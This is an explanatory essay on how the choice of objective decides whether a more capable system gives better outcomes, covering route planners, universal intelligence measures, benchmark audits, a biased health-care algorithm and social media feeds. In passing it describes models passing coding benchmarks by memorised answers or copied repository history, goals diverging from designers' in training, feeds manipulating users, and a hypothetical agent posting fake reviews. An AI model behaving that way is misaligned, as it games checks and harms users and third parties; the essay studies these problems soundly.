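# Does better general intelligence imply better outcomes? How the objective decides what "better" means

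## What does it mean to say that an intelligent system gives better outcomes?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve objectives. On that definition, we can expect a more intelligent system to achieve its objective more fully. Whether this makes things go better for the people who build and use the system depends on the objective. A stronger chess program wins more games, which is what its owner wanted. When a recommendation program gets better at drawing clicks, its users may or may not be happy with the result.

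Much of the disagreement on the subject comes from the word "better", which has no definite meaning until someone chooses how to score results.

### Outcomes, objectives and policies

An outcome is the state of the world that follows from an action, including the parts that nobody measures. An objective is a rule for scoring outcomes. People have objectives, mostly unwritten, and engineers write objectives into machines. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig (1995) call the scoring rule a performance measure: the criteria that determine how successful an agent is, where an agent is anything that perceives and acts. Somebody has to choose those criteria. A lecture slide from the National University of Singapore lists four candidates for a vacuum cleaner, which are the dirt it removes, the time it takes, the electricity it uses and the noise it makes.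 The machine that removes the most dirt may well be the noisiest.

A policy is a system's rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. A navigation app's policy turns a destination, a map and the current traffic into a route. Since the app can't know in advance how long a route will take, it can score the route by its expected value, which is the average score of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose one route takes 30 minutes four times out of five and 90 minutes one time in five. Its expected travel time is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 90 = 42 minutes, so it is faster on average than a route that always takes 50 minutes.

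Capability is how well a system can achieve a given objective. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) describes a simple system with three parts: a function that scores outcomes, a predictor that estimates the score each available action would bring, and a search for an action with a high expected score. Capability comes from the prediction and the search, and an engineer can improve both without changing the scoring function.

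General intelligence is capability across a wide range of objectives and environments. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, uses the term general-purpose AI for systems that can quickly learn to perform at a high level wherever humans can. He also doubts that one numerical scale of intelligence fits machines, since a search engine has excellent memory but no ability to plan, and a chess program has the reverse.

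The designer's objective is what the people who build or use a system want from it, whether or not they can state it. A proxy objective, or proxy, is the measurable stand-in that engineers train or tell the system to optimize. For example, a navigation app minimizes travel time as a proxy for the good trip a driver wants.

### Two route planners

Travel time is a fair proxy for how good a trip is, unless the faster route is also more dangerous. Dominique Lord and Soheil Sohrabi compared the shortest and safest routes between five metropolitan areas in Texas, using statistical models of crash risk for more than 29,000 road segments. They found that a route with an 8% shorter travel time could have a 23% higher crash risk, according to Texas A&M Engineering's *Navigation tools could steer drivers to shortest but not safest route* (2022).

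The table below compares two planners on that trade-off. Planner A minimizes travel time, and planner B minimizes travel time plus accident risk. The 8% and the 23% are the Texas figures. The 50-minute trip, the base risk of one crash in 10,000 trips and the penalty of 200,000 minutes (about 139 days) per crash are made up for the example.

| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 46 minutes | 50 minutes |
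| Chance of a crash | 1.23 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Score by travel time (lower is better) | **46.0** | 50.0 |
| Score by travel time + 200,000 × chance of a crash (lower is better) | 70.6 | **70.0** |

The planners and their routes are the same in both scoring rows, but the winner changes. Adding accidents to the score changes the winner only if each crash counts as more than about 174,000 minutes. Below that, planner A wins on both scores. The Texas study does not determine the right weight for a crash, since it did not distinguish minor crashes from severe ones.

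On some roads the choice of score makes no difference. Between Austin and Houston, the researchers' model gave a longer route that added 11% to the travel time and cut the daily probability of a crash by 1%. If that 1% is a relative cut, then with the table's invented base figures the detour adds 5.5 minutes and reduces crash risk by the equivalent of 0.2 minutes, so a planner would choose the quicker route whether or not it counted accidents.

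The table doesn't rank the planners by capability. Planner A may have the better map and the faster search, and if an engineer gave it the combined score, it might find a route that beats planner B's on both time and safety. Changing the score is common. Most navigation apps can show the fastest route, and some can show the one with the lowest carbon emissions. The University of British Columbia's *New algorithm maps safest routes for city drivers* describes an algorithm its researchers built to look for the safest route.

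### Midas and Wiener

People worried about getting exactly what they asked for long before computers existed. In Greek myth, the god Dionysus offered King Midas of Phrygia a wish, and Midas asked for a golden touch. According to Theoi's *Midas*, his food turned to gold too, and he had to go back to the god to be rid of the gift. Aristotle used the fable in *Politics* to argue that a man rich in money may still die of hunger. The power worked perfectly, and a weaker one that affected only one object in ten would have done Midas less harm because he could still have eaten most of his food.

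The mathematician Norbert Wiener applied this worry to automation in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a bottle factory that its owner programs for maximum productivity. The factory makes so many unsalable bottles that the owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In a grimmer example, engineers train a learning machine on war games to control a nuclear arsenal. Wiener thought that if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might well choose a policy that won on points but destroyed the nation.

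The fables Wiener used were the sorcerer's apprentice, the genie in the bottle and "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Midas came later, and Russell has made him the symbol of the subject. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, has reported on Russell's work under the name "the King Midas problem".

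Wiener's warning was about machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for people to step in. With such a machine, he wrote, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". A slow machine with a bad purpose is mostly a nuisance, because its owner sees the problem and switches it off. So in his account, the choice of purpose matters more as machines become more capable. He already had an example of machines getting ahead of people, since some checkers programs could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning.

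### Russell's charge against the standard model

Russell traces AI's notion of intelligence to Aristotle, who held that people take their ends as given and deliberate about the means. Later thinkers added probability and then utility, a person's own measure of how good an outcome is. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences obey certain consistency rules can be treated as maximizing expected utility. One rule is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. AI applied this idea to machines, counting them as intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. In what Russell calls the standard model, people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. The objective may be a cost function that a planner minimizes or a reward that a learning system accumulates. Economists,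 statisticians and control engineers work in much the same way.

In Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, Russell distinguishes intelligent machines, whose actions we can expect to achieve *their* objectives, from beneficial machines, whose actions we can expect to achieve *ours*. The field took a definition of intelligence that suits people, who are entitled to pursue their own ends, and applied it to machines, which have only the ends that engineers give them. It then treated intelligent machines and beneficial machines as the same thing. In *If We Succeed*, Russell writes that AI research has produced systems that are "better at making decisions", which differs from "making better decisions" whenever human and machine objectives diverge.

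In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell accepts that the standard model still works as a special case, for tasks where people can specify the objective completely and correctly. Puzzles and board games come close to this, but medical treatment does not, because patients, relatives, doctors, insurers and taxpayers all have preferences that nobody knows in full at the start of a case.

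Russell's favorite example of the failure is the social media feed. Companies program the algorithm that selects posts to maximize clickthrough, the rate at which users click on what they see. The algorithm can raise clickthrough by learning what people like, but also by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. In the lecture *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, Russell concludes, "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" The evidence behind the example is thin. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the support he cites for the manipulation claim is a magazine article he co-wrote, and he says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization. The mechanism is plausible, but he does not measure how much real feeds change people in this way.

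The same lecture contains the opposite slogan, "The better the AI, the better the outcome!", for the design Russell prefers. In that design, the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from what people do. Researchers model this as an assistance game, in which a human knows the reward function and a robot has to maximize it without knowing it. Under certain assumptions about the robot's initial beliefs, they can prove that the robot's value to the human is never negative, meaning that on average it does at least as much good as harm. This is weaker than the slogan because it doesn't show whether each further gain in capability helps.

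### Three claims in one question

"Does more intelligence give better outcomes?" can mean any of these:

1. A more intelligent system scores higher on its own objective.
2. A more intelligent system acquires a better objective.
3. When a system becomes more intelligent, people get more of what they want.

Almost by definition, a more intelligent system scores higher on its own objective. In a talk quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2022), Russell says, "The more intelligent the machine, the more likely it is to complete that objective." A less intelligent system can still score higher on a single trial by luck, so the claim is about expected scores.

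It is a much stronger claim that intelligence improves the objective itself, and this does not follow from any definition. Soares denies it, arguing that knowing something is a powerful optimizer does not tell you what it optimizes. Philosophers call the general form of his view the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

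The subject matters to people outside it because intelligent systems could help people get more of what they want. Russell estimates that giving everyone on Earth a respectable rich-country standard of living would raise world output almost tenfold, and he thinks general-purpose AI could achieve this mainly by making better use of existing technology.

People often argue straight from higher scores to human benefit. A little notation shows what that argument leaves out. Let V be the system's objective and U the people's objective, and let an upgrade replace an old policy with a new one. Greater intelligence gives

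E[V | new policy] > E[V | old policy],

where E stands for expected value. The conclusion that people care about is

E[U | new policy] > E[U | old policy].

The second line follows from the first if U and V are the same objective, or if U = aV + b with a > 0, because rescaling V in this way keeps expected values in the same order. Without some such premise that the system's objective matches people's, the conclusion does not follow.

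A system whose objective nearly matches a person's can still lead to worse outcomes for them, even in ordinary situations. For example, a traveler must reach the airport within an hour. Her old route planner always uses a road that takes 50 minutes. An upgraded planner finds a road that takes 30 minutes four times out of five and 90 minutes the fifth time. The upgrade is better at minimizing expected travel time, which falls from 50 minutes to 42, but it makes her miss one flight in five, where before she missed none. She is worse off even though a shorter trip is never worse under either objective.

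Some early computer scientists thought that a machine's objective would automatically match what people wanted. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, Arthur Samuel of IBM was replying to Wiener when he wrote in *Science*, in September 1960, that a machine "is not a genie". In the passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, "as specified in advance", or follow from them by rules that the programmer laid down. Even if Samuel was right, the bottle factory would still ruin its owner, because the owner specified maximum productivity when he wanted a profit.

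Machine learning adds a second possible mismatch, between the objective that engineers specify and the one that the trained system acquires. Soares offers human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favored only genetic fitness, yet it produced people who value love, good food and beauty for their own sake and who use birth control. He expects trained systems, by default, to acquire goals that correlate with the designer's during training but diverge from them in new circumstances. The argument rests on one case, and evolution differs from engineering in many ways, but it does show that specifying the right objective may not be enough.

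Whether an outcome is better also depends on which people are counted, because an app can match its user's objective perfectly and still leave others worse off. A driver who cares little about safety may be content with planner A's route, but a crash also injures other people on the road. For this reason, Sohrabi warned that letting individual users choose between time and safety could have unfair consequences.

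The inference holds even if the two objectives don't match perfectly, as long as U and V rank the old and new policies the same way, as travel time and total cost do on the road from Austin to Houston. This agreement may not last, because a more capable system finds options that a weaker one never reached, and the two objectives may rank those differently. The traveler's old planner was safe for her only because it had never found the faster road. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes it, describes the same problem.

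## Can one system be more intelligent than another whatever the objective?

To measure general intelligence, someone has to decide how to score each task and how much each task counts toward the total. General intelligence can seem to avoid the choice of an objective, because most people will call one system more intelligent than another if it does better at chess, tax law and nearly everything else, without asking what it is for. The best-known attempt to score and weight tasks neutrally is a formula from 2007.

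### Universal intelligence, term by term

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, condensed many experts' definitions into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote it as a sum, which in slightly changed notation is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × R(π, μ).

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence score, and π is the agent's policy, which can use everything that has happened so far. The agent can be a program or a person pressing buttons.

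The sum runs over environments, each written μ. An environment responds to the agent's actions with observations and a numerical reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, two coins are tossed and the player guesses the number of heads, keeping both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. The agent isn't told the goal, so it has to work it out from the rewards.

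R(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter cap it at 1.

The remaining term, 2^(−K(μ)), is the environment's weight. The formula covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the weight. An environment that takes 20 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 30.

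The formula gives higher scores to systems that can do a wider range of things. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well in the past scores higher. No program can compute K in general, so the formula is a definition and can't be used directly as a test.

Objectives enter the measure first through the reward, because whoever writes an environment decides what earns reward in it. Legg and Hutter concede that the physical universe does not define rewards for particular agents, and that a more accurate framework would include a separate goal system to evaluate the state of the world. They make that system part of the environment for convenience. If the agent controlled the reward, the measure would be meaningless, because a perfect agent could give itself the maximum.

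People who agree on what earns points may still disagree on how long to wait for them. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points per round, and another that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds, the first agent has about 90 points and the second has 36. The second catches up at round 640 and leads from then on.

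### How the weights decide the ranking

Objectives also affect the comparison through the weights. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game, and two agents with the expected rewards below. The numbers are made up, and real environments would need much longer programs.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward in the maze | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Expected reward in the card game | 0.3 | 0.8 |
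| Score if the maze takes 1 bit and the card game 2 | **0.525** | 0.450 |
| Score if the maze takes 2 bits and the card game 1 | 0.375 | **0.525** |

Agent A scores higher whenever the maze has more than 1.25 times the weight of the card game. As with the two route planners, only the scoring has changed, this time because the programs' lengths depend on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for shuffling cards makes the card game shorter to describe. In the formula, a reference machine, which is an idealized computer that can run any program, takes the place of the language.

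If agent A had done better in both environments, no choice of weights could have put agent B ahead. To be more intelligent whatever the objective, a system would have to do better in every environment.

### No free lunch

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all search methods perform equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally. This assumes that no method looks in the same place twice.

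Suppose three boxes each hold a coin or nothing, which makes eight possible arrangements, and a searcher may open two boxes. He finds at least one coin in six of the eight arrangements, whichever box he opens first and whatever rule he uses to pick the second. No rule does better than another because the contents of one box carry no information about the others.

Now suppose that coins always come in neighboring pairs, so only two arrangements are possible: left and middle, or middle and right. A searcher who starts in the middle always finds a coin at once, while one who starts on the left does so only half the time. Starting in the middle works better because it fits the pattern in how the coins are placed.

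The usual reply to the theorems is that the real world is not an even mix of all possible problems. When the computer scientist Bruce Edmonds argued that the theorems make universal intelligence impossible, Legg and Hutter answered that they do not weight all problems equally. They also point out that intelligence tests assume simple patterns. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

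The reply preserves the idea that one method can be better than another, but the ranking then depends on which patterns we expect the world to have. Legg and Hutter give an example in which the expectation fails. A man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. At first, he hands over the note whenever the player says yes. By the 13th note, a bright player has learned to always say yes, but this time he is shot for it. A dim player who has missed the pattern may answer no and live. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because it was the best bet given what the player knew.

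*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight. Someone who believes the world is full of patterns could also doubt that a program's length on one particular machine is the right measure of them.

### The choice of reference machine

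Changing the reference machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. But even a 20-bit change in K changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided that the machines were simple.

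Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) used AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, to show how large the effect can be. No computer can run AIXI, but it gets the highest possible score as long as it uses the same reference machine as the formula. An agent that plans just as well but tries to minimize reward gets the lowest possible score, so the measure can put equally powerful planners at opposite ends of the scale because their goals differ.

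The proof uses an environment in which only the first action matters. One action leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, and the other leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter then give this environment 99.9% of the total weight, so an agent that picks heaven scores above 0.999 and one that picks hell scores below 0.001. If AIXI's first action is the one that leads to hell, its score is therefore close to the minimum.

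They also proved, in the other direction, that for any policy a computer can run, some choice of weights puts its score as close to the top score as we like. This includes the policy of doing nothing.

AIXI also depends on a reference machine, which supplies its initial beliefs. With an unlucky choice of machine, AIXI starts nearly certain that departing from some arbitrary policy means never receiving reward again. It then follows that policy as long as the policy yields tolerable rewards, and never learns that its belief was wrong because it never tries anything else. In a task of predicting random-looking bits, such an AIXI may get only a third of them right, while coin flips would get half.

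Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural. We could allow only machines that are easy to translate to and from a standard one, but someone would have to choose the standard. They cite Markus Müller's attempt to find a natural machine mathematically by looking for a stable pattern in how readily machines imitate one another, but no such pattern exists. Leike and Hutter's result leaves open whether sensible machines rank realistic agents similarly, but it shows that we can't tell from the formula alone which machines are sensible.

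Another of their theorems, which uses no weights, shows that no policy dominates any other across all computable environments. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But at the first point where two policies act differently, an environment can give a reward of 1 forever for one choice and 0 forever for the other, so either policy can be made to do better. If "whatever the objective" is taken literally, no system is more intelligent than another.

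### One scale or many

People still rank minds, but they disagree about whether the ranking reflects anything real. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call the two camps realists and pluralists. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity that scientists can measure in a person, a crow or a program. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each suited to its own setting, and no common scale for them.

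Pluralists cite the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking the distance and direction it has traveled. The same method would fail badly in a forest, where obstacles get in the way and landmarks are more useful. A realist can reply that ants and humans are solving the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty, with different equipment. The pluralist answers that human observers impose the description "path planning" on the ant.

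Oldenburg and colleagues point out that pluralism has a drawback too. If every strategy that lets a creature survive counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything. They also describe a middle position, which allows comparisons that specify an objective, such as "more intelligent at this task".

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in 2019 to measure a system's intelligence by how efficiently it acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. On this view, a program that masters a game after ten rounds is more intelligent than one that needs ten million, even if both end up playing equally well. The definition separates learning from stored knowledge, unlike a plain test score. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), uses unfamiliar puzzles for this reason. But someone still has to choose the range of tasks and decide what counts as skill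 in each.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), which surveys definitions of intelligence, calls the reward-based definition simple and fruitful but notes the criticism that rewards are hard to define precisely. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) defines intelligence without goals or rewards. He divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of the system's full description. Outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict another.

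On this measure, a table of all 100 single-digit products, which takes about 700 bits, scores about 0.01. Adding roughly 100 bits of rules for carrying turns the table into a method that multiplies numbers of any length. For numbers with n digits, the method scores about 6.6n/800, which grows without limit as n increases, while the program stays the same size. Choi says that a system with this property knows its domain, whereas the table has only memorized it.

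Choi's density score captures something real about generalization, but he says it is always relative to a chosen domain, such as arithmetic or chess. It also ignores whether the outputs are correct. A program that multiplies properly and then adds one to every answer would score almost the same as one that gets every answer right, because it is only slightly longer. Special-purpose machines also score higher than brains or language models, whose descriptions are enormous. Choi accepts this as a drawback of breadth, but it means the score can't rank systems by general intelligence.

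### Scores that rise together

A general ranking can be useful without covering every computable environment. People care about only a tiny fraction of them, and within that fraction, high scores on one test tend to go with high scores on others. Psychologists have long seen this pattern in people's scores on mental tests, and they call the common factor behind those scores *g*.

The weights matter much less when systems that score higher on one test also tend to score higher on the others. If agent A in the table scored 0.85 in the card game instead of 0.3, it would beat agent B under any positive weights. Real systems rarely lead on every test, but if most of their scores are correlated, most reasonable weightings will produce nearly the same order.

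Language models show a similar pattern as they grow. Oldenburg and colleagues note that performance improves along smooth curves in language modeling, reasoning and tasks that mix text with other media. Realists take this as a sign of one underlying process, while pluralists attribute it to tuning models for particular benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The research organization Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index on the assumption that one number can summarize a model's results. The index combines scores from many benchmarks to estimate each model's general capability and each benchmark's difficulty.

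Such an index helps someone choose between an old model and a much stronger new one, and the theorems about heaven and hell are no reason to ignore it. It is less useful for explaining why the scores move together. Developers usually give a larger model more computing power and more data of every kind, which could raise all its scores even if no single capacity underlies them. Psychologists likewise dispute whether *g* is a real capacity or a useful statistical summary.

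A common factor also covers only the abilities the tests measure. If no test checks whether a model respects its user's wishes, a high index is at best indirect evidence that it does.

### A benchmark is an objective

A benchmark's scoring rule is a proxy for what its makers wanted to measure. SWE-bench, a test of programming ability from 2023, is a good example because OpenAI has checked benchmarks derived from it in detail. Its problems come from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source projects. A model is given the report or request along with the code, and writes a change that has to pass hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

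The 500 still contained many bad problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and the most common flaw, found in 35.5%, was a test that required details missing from the problem's description. One problem asks for a tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data to expect. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that calls the function something else gets no credit.

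The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, but that is still about 82 of the full 500, or 16%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so flawed problems could account for much of what remained unsolved. OpenAI sells models and may have an interest in blaming the test for their failures, but it also reported less flattering findings. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a required parameter from the project's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the problems or their solutions from memory.

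OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with human checks found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate panel of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. The LessWrong forum discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* includes a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Unsolvable tasks are only some of the broken ones, since a task can also be broken by being too easy to pass.

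Some tests in SWE-Bench Pro were too lenient and accepted incomplete work. The top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so the broken tasks that the leading model passed must make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Some models also copied answers from the projects' saved histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

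Flaws like these can reverse a ranking, as the weights did for the maze and the card game. Suppose one model fixes a bug and gives its new function a sensible name, while another fixes it and uses the name the project's maintainers chose, which it has memorized. The benchmark ranks the second model higher, although a user who only wanted the bug fixed would be equally happy with either.

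## How does the choice of objective decide which system counts as better?

A flawed scoring rule in a coding benchmark misranks models. When software makes decisions about people, its scoring rule also determines who gets help. In one of the best-documented cases, an American health-care algorithm was meant to identify the patients who needed the most care by predicting which ones would cost the most.

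### Predicting cost to find the sick

Many American health systems run care-management programs that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to choose candidates. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The researchers had its scores, its inputs, the target it was built to predict and the patients' later health records, a set of data that outsiders rarely get for a commercial product.

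The study followed 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, according to the full text in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its program, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

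Around the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, while White patients with the same score had 3.8. A count of diagnoses misses any illness that no doctor has found, so Obermeyer and colleagues also looked at test results. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function.

The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected for the program rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

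### Why better cost prediction would not have closed the gap

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients' later costs were $5,147 and White patients' were $4,995. An engineer who checked only the cost predictions would have found almost nothing wrong.

The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but people with insurance may still go without care because they live far from a clinic, can't leave work or don't trust doctors. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". For example, if one of two equally ill patients will cost less because she sees doctors less often, a perfect predictor of cost ranks her lower.

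They then built three new predictors, changing only the target. The table shows the share of all patients' costs and illnesses that came from the 3% of patients each predictor ranked highest. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | **16.5%** | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
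| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | **21.5%** | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | **14.8%** | 26.7% |

Each predictor is best at finding what it was built to find, so which of the three is best overall depends on the column chosen. The share of Black patients almost doubles from the first row to the last, even though the differences in the first three columns are modest enough that a buyer might reasonably treat the predictors as interchangeable.

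Giving an algorithm more information can make it worse at what its designers want. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show this with software that predicts arrests as a proxy for crime. Take two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. If neighborhood has little effect on how people behave, that person has probably committed fewer offenses, because police there catch a larger share of them. That person is therefore less likely than the other to offend again, but more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighborhood data so that the software predicts arrests more accurately would then make it worse at predicting crime.

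Their theorem gives the general condition. Let G be the amount by which the extra information reduces the average squared error in predicting the proxy. Let C be the average covariance between the new prediction and the true outcome among people who looked identical before the information arrived. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Then

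change in squared error on the true outcome = G − 2C.

If the proxy and the true outcome are the same, C equals G and the error falls by G. If C is less than half of G, the error on the true outcome rises. If C is zero or negative, that error rises by at least as much as the error on the proxy falls.

If the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise, more information generally helps, so the result doesn't justify withholding information from algorithms. However, developers can measure G but usually not C, because they don't observe the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate criminal behavior for their tests. Whether to include neighborhood as an input therefore depends on what developers believe about policing and crime.

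### What happened to the health-care algorithm

The algorithm's maker, Optum, repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patient records. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the company to change the algorithm's prediction target from future cost to an index that combined health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

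Optum nevertheless called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. It said that the cost model was only one of many things meant to guide selection, along with the doctor's expertise. But the hospital's records show that doctors there corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the study's own test. Picking those with the most predicted chronic illnesses at each score would have given 26.9%.

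New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company, either to show that the Impact Pro algorithm was not discriminatory or to stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. The 84% reduction came from a test on the manufacturer's data, and the 2019 paper describes a wider rollout only as a goal. The reduction is therefore evidence that a better target works, but it doesn't show that hospitals received one.

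A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, supports the change of target with a different measure, AEq, which compares how learnable each group's data are. Among patients ranked as high-risk by total cost, the score differed by 0.47 between Black and White patients. When the target was chronic illnesses, there was no statistically significant difference. But differences remained among lower-risk patients with either target, so the new target helped most in the high-risk group, where hospitals select patients automatically.

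### Clicks and stated preferences

The health-care algorithm's buyers partly shared its objective, since hospitals want to control costs. Social media companies also benefit from their proxy, because clicks and replies bring in advertising money. Russell offered few measurements to support his criticism of feeds.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for its users with the most recent posts from the accounts those users followed. The algorithm showed more emotionally charged posts and more hostility toward political opponents. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked.

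The researchers also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced angry and hostile material, but it may also have strengthened echo chambers, in which people mostly see views they already share. The engagement ranking is better for a company that wants clicks, but not for a user who wants a calmer feed, who is better served by the stated-preference ranking. Someone who wants citizens to hear from their opponents may dislike both. Stated preferences are also a proxy, since a user may ask for serious news and be glad to get jokes. The audit compared posts and people's reactions to them, so it did not test Russell's claim that feeds change their users.

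### Operator, user and society

The people who run an AI system, the people who use it and everyone else may each rank two systems differently. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, in which a system achieves its operator's goals, from social alignment, which also accounts for its effects on other people. In a social media feed, the company is the operator and the user is a third party to the company's arrangement with its advertisers. With a personal assistant, the user may be the operator.

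Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent, whose interests or information may differ. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies this theory to AI. He imagines a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months from a $100,000 investment, and asks whether the instruction carries unstated limits. An agent that posted fake reviews might do very well by the user's measure while harming the shoppers who believed them.

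For a milder example, suppose a navigation company upgrades its route planner. The new version finds shortcuts through a residential area, which save drivers time and attract customers but bring the residents noise and danger. The table gives made-up figures for each group's daily benefit in dollars.

| | Old planner | New planner | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company (operator) | 100 | 130 | +30 |
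| Drivers (users) | 500 | 540 | +40 |
| Residents | 0 | −90 | −90 |
| Society as a whole | 600 | 580 | −20 |

The new planner is more capable and does what both the company and its customers want, but society as a whole is $20 a day worse off. Neither the company nor the drivers have a reason to reject the upgrade unless somebody makes them pay for the harm to residents. Economists call such an uncompensated effect on others an externality.

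### Why no neutral total settles the matter

The answer in the table's last row depends on valuing the residents' loss at $90, so it is less impartial than it seems. If the loss were worth $60, the upgrade would make society $10 a day better off. The price put on noise and danger also depends on people's wealth, because a poor resident may be willing to pay less than a rich one to avoid the same disturbance.

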